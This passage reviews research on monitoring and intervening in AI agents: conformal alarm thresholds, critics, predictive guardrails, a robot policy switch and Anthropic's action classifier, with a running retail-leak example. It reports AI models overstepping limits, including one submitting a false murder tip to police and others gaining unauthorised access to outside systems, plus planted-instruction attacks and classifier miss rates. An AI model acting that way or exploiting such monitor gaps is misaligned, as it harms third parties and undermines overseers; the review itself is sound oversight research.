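*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the decision whether a phone-operating agent should carry out each action. Before every tap, swipe or typed entry, one model scores how harmful the action would be on the current screen. The agent carries out the action if the score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, a second model recommends asking the user, reconsidering or stopping.

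Conformal risk control sets the threshold. The loss is 1 if the agent carries out a harmful action and 0 otherwise. If the calibration actions and the next action are exchangeable, the expected loss is at most the chosen limit, α. Actions from one episode depend on one another, so a calibration set of 1,000 actions may represent far fewer independent cases.

The limit applies to single steps, so with α = 5% and six steps per episode, up to 30% of episodes could contain a harmful action that the agent carries out. When violations are rare, an agent may satisfy the limit even if it carries out every action. For example, if 20 of the retailer's 1,000 six-step episodes contain one leak each, only 0.33% of all actions are leaks, which is below the 5% limit.

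The retailer could apply the same theorem to whole episodes. Each episode would end at the first rejected action, and the loss would be 1 if the agent carried out a harmful action before then. Making the threshold more permissive can never lower this loss, so the proof still works.

Feng and colleagues' formula divides the number of harmful actions the agent carries out on its own by the number of all actions it proposes. Setting α = 1% can therefore allow more than 1% of the actions it carries out on its own to be harmful, although they suggest that 1% is the limit. If an agent proposes 100 actions and carries out 40, one of which is harmful, the loss is 1%, but 2.5% of the actions carried out are harmful.

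A test on 1,075 held-out actions set a 5% limit on the share that were both harmful and carried out. That share was 2.42%, and the agent carried out 90% of all the actions. In another test at the same threshold, the agent carried out 93% of the actions, and 5.67% were both harmful and carried out, which is above the limit. The second model had probably released some actions that the threshold had rejected, and the theorem does not cover such releases.

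Feng and colleagues also ran the system on 150 harmful phone tasks that they wrote themselves. Harmful actions that were executed made up 4.37% of its steps, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, an agent run without protection. They report a "Goal Achievement Rate" of 79.8% for their system and 44.4% for AutoGLM, but by their formula this is the share of steps carried out, not the share of goals reached. On 150 harmless tasks, the system intervened in 0.42% of steps.

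### Limits on a whole run

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) gives a guarantee for a complete run, but the guarantee concerns classification errors rather than harmful acts. In its two-stage pipeline, a language model first classifies network traffic, for instance as normal or as an attack that floods a server, and then identifies the variant of the attack. Each stage outputs a conformal prediction set, and the run fails if either set misses the true label.

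If the stages fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both fail with probability q, then

P(at least one stage fails) = p₁ + p₂ − q

An operator who doesn't know q but wants a 10% limit for the run can allow each stage 5%. Li tested this on six language models and two datasets. Both prediction sets contained the true label in 92.7% of runs on average, against a target of 90%. One of the 12 model-dataset pairs fell slightly short, at 89.4%.

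This limit concerns misclassification. An agent can still take a harmful action after everything in a run has been classified correctly, and an attack can be misclassified without the agent breaking any rule. The limit also can't serve as an alarm, because nobody knows during the run whether a set has missed the true label. Li separates this failure rate from the rate at which an agent would call for help, and measures only the failure rate.

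When both stages tend to fail on the same inputs, q is large and the simple bound is too cautious. An operator can estimate the chance of any failure from enough audited runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one joint failure, the operator needs about 3/q runs, or 300 if q is 1%. With large enough audits, counting failed runs directly gave a bound 13.7% tighter than the simple one. The bound from combining separate bounds for p₁, p₂ and q was only 0.6% tighter.

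Longer pipelines are harder to assess, because the overlaps between pairs of stages no longer determine how many runs contain a failure. Li constructs two three-stage pipelines in which each stage fails half the time and each pair of stages fails together 27% of the time. In one pipeline, 73% of runs contain a failure, and in the other, 96% do. Li therefore recommends calibrating the stages jointly when an operator can see all their scores. The retailer already does this when it sets its threshold on each episode's highest score.

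In an early version of the experiment, failures at the two stages had a correlation of 0.78. Li found that the second label only renamed the first in all 20,958 audited samples. With a second task that required a separate judgement, the average correlation fell to 0.30. A retailer would create the same false agreement by deriving its "leak" label from its "suspicious request" label.

Li also tested classifiers calibrated on one dataset on traffic from the other. In all 12 combinations, the prediction sets never contained the true label, even where the classifier's top prediction was right 78% of the time. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, because no label scored well enough to pass the threshold set on the original dataset. An operator can see that a set is empty without knowing the true label, so a sudden run of empty sets would be a reason to stop relying on the calibration.

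## What happens when a warning is acted on

When an alarm sounds, the retailer has to decide whether to interrupt the agent. Interrupting is worthwhile if

p × r × H > c

Here p is the probability that the agent will break the rule during the episode if nobody intervenes, r is the share of those violations that the intervention prevents, H is the harm from one violation, and c is the loss from interrupting, including any damage to an episode that would have stayed compliant.

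Suppose a leak costs the retailer $400 and an interruption costs $40 in staff time and delay. In the earlier example with 600 opened records, the probability of a leak was 3.3% after the agent opened the record and 25% after the supplier asked for customer details.

| Moment | Who reviews the case | p | r | Harm averted | Interrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record opened | A careful employee | 3.3% | 80% | $11 | No |
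| Supplier's request | A careful employee | 25% | 80% | $80 | Yes |
| Supplier's request | A hurried employee | 25% | 30% | $30 | No |

The retailer can't get p or r from a limit on false alarms. In the earlier comparison of two agents with the same alarm, 11% of alarms were correct for one agent and 94% for the other. A careful review would prevent about $37 of harm per alarm for the first agent, which is less than the review costs, and about $302 for the second. The retailer therefore needs a calibrated probability and must measure what its interventions achieve.

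### An accurate critic that lowers success

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured how acting on warnings changes task success. Their monitor, which they call a critic, is a small language model that predicts after each step whether the agent will fail. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on 21 tasks kept out of its training.

The system intervened when the critic's estimated probability of failure was above 60%. The rollback version undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, while the append version kept the action and added a warning. The researchers tried both versions with the critic's raw probabilities and with rescaled ones. The table shows the best of these four variants for each agent, which makes the interventions look slightly better than they were. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that require reasoning and web use.

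| Tasks | Agent | Success without critic | Success with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% |

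Interventions helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed anyway. On HotPotQA, the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to give a correct answer. After a rollback, the agent often dropped that answer and ran an unnecessary search instead.

Better timing would have helped only a little. Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA was 57% with no intervention, 51% with the critic intervening at its usual threshold, and 49% when intervening equally often at random steps. No threshold between 0.4 and 0.9 gave more than 54%. Even if the system had intervened only in episodes that were going to fail, success would have risen by four to eight percentage points across the three agents.

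Even after rescaling, the critic's probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of 13 to 15 percentage points, so the study does not test a well-calibrated critic. But more accurate probabilities would not have changed how MiniMax reacted to being interrupted.

#### The test before deployment

Vasudev and colleagues propose running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic. Let p be the share that fail without it, r the share of those failures that succeed with it, and d the share of successes that fail with it. Then

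change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

and the critic helps only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the rule predicted a gain. On all 202 tasks, the best variant gained 2.8 points.

For the pilot's own tasks, the rule is another way of writing the difference between two success rates. It adds information only if the failure rate later changes while r and d stay the same. The estimate of d is also rough, because if the pilot ran each task three times, its 10.7% success rate amounts to only 16 successes, nine of which the critic disrupted.

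Some recoveries and disruptions happen by chance. On HotPotQA, picking the better of two ordinary runs would raise Qwen's success from 57% to 68%, so about 11% of tasks fail on a first run but succeed on a second without any intervention. A pilot should therefore also compare repeated runs of the agent without intervention. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions given the same number of attempts.

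Stopping or restarting a run can still save money. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a method that restarts unpromising runs and uses 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens at a 5% false positive rate. The early checks on internal activations described above saved tokens in the same way. Dubey's repairs raised task success when a reliable check identified the error.

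For policy violations, the retailer has to weigh prevented leaks and spoiled episodes differently. If 2% of episodes would otherwise contain a leak and the intervention prevents 80% of those leaks (r = 80%), it will spoil episodes more often than it prevents leaks once it spoils more than about 1.6% of compliant episodes. But if a leak costs $400 and a spoiled episode costs $20, the retailer could accept spoiling up to about 33% of compliant episodes, before counting staff time. A pilot of 50 tasks would contain only one violation on average, so the retailer would have to estimate r from staged leaks.

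### Advisory and binding predictions

A guardrail can also predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. In *SAFEPRED*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built one for agents that operate a computer. Their example is an agent that gets a project running by changing the system's Python version, which can break other programs later.

SafePred works as follows:

1. The agent proposes one or more actions.
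2. A language model acting as a world model predicts each action's immediate effect and its longer-term consequences, and lists the rules it would violate.
3. A fixed formula turns the violations into a risk score, and the agent may choose any action whose score is at or below a threshold.
4. If no action qualifies, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes new actions, up to a maximum number of attempts.

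Chen and colleagues report safety performance above 97.6% on two benchmarks and task performance up to 21.4% better than guardrails that judge only the current action. The improvement in task performance comes from WASP, a benchmark of planted instructions. They class every attack in WASP as a short-term risk, so the improvement isn't evidence for the long-term predictions.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of design with four agents. Without prediction, each agent acted on its own judgement. With *advisory* prediction, it could query the world model about an action but was free to ignore the prediction. With *binding* prediction, a gate checked proposed actions and returned the risky ones for revision. By default, the same language model served as both agent and world model.

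The next table shows safety and completion scores, each from 0 to 100, on HarnessAudit, which covers digital office work. The safety score falls when an agent oversteps limits on tools, resources or information. The completion score includes partial credit.

| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: advisory | Safety: binding | Completion: none | Completion: advisory | Completion: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
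| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Binding prediction improved safety for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but reduced task completion for three of them. Advice improved safety for two agents and worsened it for the other two. The agents sought advice in 25% to 47% of runs. They then changed their next action about nine times in ten, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

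On IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks, the benefit mostly disappeared. The table shows the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe.

| Agent | None | Advisory | Binding | Advisory runs in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 7% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% | 16% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% | 0% |

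GPT-5.6-Terra scored 5.5 points lower when advice was available, even though it never requested a prediction, so differences of that size can arise without any prediction. Only Gemini's gain and GLM's loss under binding prediction are larger. Gemini's percentages are consistent with 32 of 157 runs without prediction and 31 of 94 with binding prediction, so the two groups may not contain the same tasks.

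Binding prediction used about 850,000 tokens per office task, compared with 135,000 without prediction, and about 141,000 per household task, compared with 45,000.

#### Predictions further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven world models on recorded runs. Given the run so far and a proposed action, each model predicted whether the action at a specified later step would be risky. The predictions extended up to six actions ahead in the office tasks and three in the household tasks, counting the proposed action as the first.

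Several models caught a much smaller share of risky actions after the first action, while their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. Most actions are harmless, so a model can be accurate while missing many of the risky ones. The decline was not steady for every model, and some household curves recovered at the last step.

This test is stricter than early warning requires. A model that predicted a leak at step 4 would fail if the leak came at step 5, but the retailer would still have had a useful warning.

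#### Safety gains from corrupted predictions

Zhao and colleagues then altered the feedback that Qwen3.5-27B received in the office tasks under binding prediction.

| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgement reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

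Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents don't faithfully use the content of predictions. The test that replaced the explanation with irrelevant text supports a narrower conclusion, because the risk judgement stayed the same and the gate could still block risky actions. Without a useful explanation, the agent stayed safe but completed less of its work.

When the judgement was reversed, the gate let through what the world model rated risky and blocked what it rated safe. The agent then completed hardly anything, so it had few opportunities to break a rule.

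The sandbox ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result against the rules. This was no safer than using ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the runs. In some recorded cases, an agent with advisory predictions treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without checking further.

Neither SafePred nor this experiment uses compliant episodes to set a threshold that limits false alarms. The results show how agents respond to predictions but do not test a conformal alarm.

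### Handing control to a stronger robot policy

An intervention can replace the agent instead of correcting it. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) uses an alarm to switch a simulated robot arm from a small policy with 450 million parameters to one with 4.1 billion. A probe estimates the risk of failure from the small policy's internal activations, with an AUROC of 0.76 over the first 30% of a run.

The alarm threshold is set using steps from successful runs, with a target false-trigger rate of 10% per step. Chen notes that steps within a run depend on one another, so this rate is not a guarantee for whole runs. The system never switches during the first 20% of a run, to avoid disrupting it too early. It also limits the number of switches.

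Chen tested each method on the same 700 starting conditions. The small policy failed in 646 of them and succeeded in the other 54. One comparison system switched as much as AEGIS and at similar points in the run, but without using the probe. Another switched at random steps.

| Method | Failures recovered | Successes disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 65 of 646 | 10 of 54 |
| Same amount of switching, without the probe | 30 of 646 | 17 of 54 |
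| Random switching | 33 of 646 | 10 of 54 |

The probe roughly doubled the number of recoveries, but it disrupted as many successes as random switching did. AEGIS helped overall because failures were so common. By the formula of Vasudev and colleagues, switching at these rates helps only if the small policy fails more than about 65% of the time. If it failed half the time and the rates stayed the same, switching would lower the success rate by about four percentage points. Because this estimate is based on only 54 successes, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 50% to 75%.

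The size of AEGIS's advantage over the two comparisons is also uncertain, because the simulator gave different outcomes on different machines for some starting conditions. When Chen resampled these outcomes, AEGIS always stayed ahead, but its typical lead in the share of failures recovered fell from about 5 percentage points to about 2.5.

Switching to a stronger policy is not always the best response to a warning. The stronger policy succeeded in only 36% of runs when it had control throughout. Returning the robot to an earlier point and trying again recovered 15.5% of failures, compared with 10.1% for AEGIS. Chen says in one place that this method uses only the small policy and in another that it uses a strong one, so the reason for its advantage is unclear.

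### Blocking actions in systems in use

Violations in real systems can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the form was a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, sent on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later.

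Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. One happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A later, wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity. Searches like these cannot prevent violations, because they find them only after the event.

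A classifier that checks an agent's actions before they run can block them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for Anthropic's coding agent. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the tools' outputs. A fast first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one determines whether to block them.

| Test set | Error | First check alone | Both checks |
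|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 8% and 30%. The false alarm rate of 0.4% is per action. If errors were independent, 33% of compliant sessions with 100 actions would have at least one false alarm.

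Anthropic limits the disruption from these errors by letting the agent continue after a block. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. This makes c small in the decision rule, so blocking is worthwhile even when harm is unlikely.

Asking a person to review a warning can prevent little harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through permission requests, one of which the company had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers might pay more attention to a rare alarm than to a routine request. Still, if the retailer's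 staff prevented only 13.6% of leaks, reviewing a case with a 25% chance of a leak would cost $40 and avert $14 of harm on average.

The same page includes a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company to compare results with and without a classifier. In its 72 scenarios, planted instructions were meant to make an agent do something harmful. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automatic review, a reduction of about 69%. Attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded 0.09% of the time without its classifier and never with it, so the test shows little about how much that classifier helps.

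Neither of Anthropic's two accounts of auto mode reports a lead time or a calibrated probability. The classifier gives a yes-or-no verdict on an action the agent has already proposed. In the laptop case, it could stop the email at step 5 but would give no warning at step 4.

### Outcomes that an intervention hides

When the retailer stops an episode at step 4, it never learns whether the agent would have sent the customer's record. Suppose its alarm has a 10% false alarm rate and a 20% miss rate, and 20 of 1,000 episodes would contain a leak. The retailer stops 114 episodes and sees four leaks in the other 886. If it estimates the base rate from those 886 episodes, it gets 0.45%, when the true rate is 2%. It might also count all 114 stopped episodes as prevented leaks, when only 16 were.

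The episodes the retailer stops are the ones it most needs for calibrating a probability. In the earlier example, 15 of the 200 highest-scoring episodes (7.5%) contained a leak. If the retailer stops all 200 and counts them as violating, its estimate becomes 100%. If it counts them as compliant, the estimate becomes zero, and if it leaves them out, it has no estimate.

An intervention cannot change anything that happened before the first alarm, so the current limit on false alarms remains valid. But recalibrating only on episodes that ran to the end lowers the threshold each time, as shown earlier. A threshold set on the leaks that remain visible would also be too low and would cause more false alarms, because these are the leaks the alarm missed, and their scores are low.

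One remedy is to ignore a random tenth of the alarms and count each of those episodes ten times. This removes the bias, but in 1,000 episodes only about 11 alarms would be ignored, with one or two leaks among them. Observing 19 leaks this way would take about 12,000 episodes and would mean letting 19 real leaks happen.

The retailer could instead let a stopped agent continue in the kind of simulated copy it would use to stage leaks. This avoids the harm, but a simulated supplier may not reply as the real one would. Chen avoided the problem in simulation by running the small policy alone from the same starting conditions, which showed how each run would have ended without a switch.

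The earlier the retailer stops the agent, the less evidence it has about whether the warning was right. If it blocks the email at step 5, just before the agent sends it, it can read the message and check whether it contains the customer's record, but if it stops the agent at step 4, there is no message to check.
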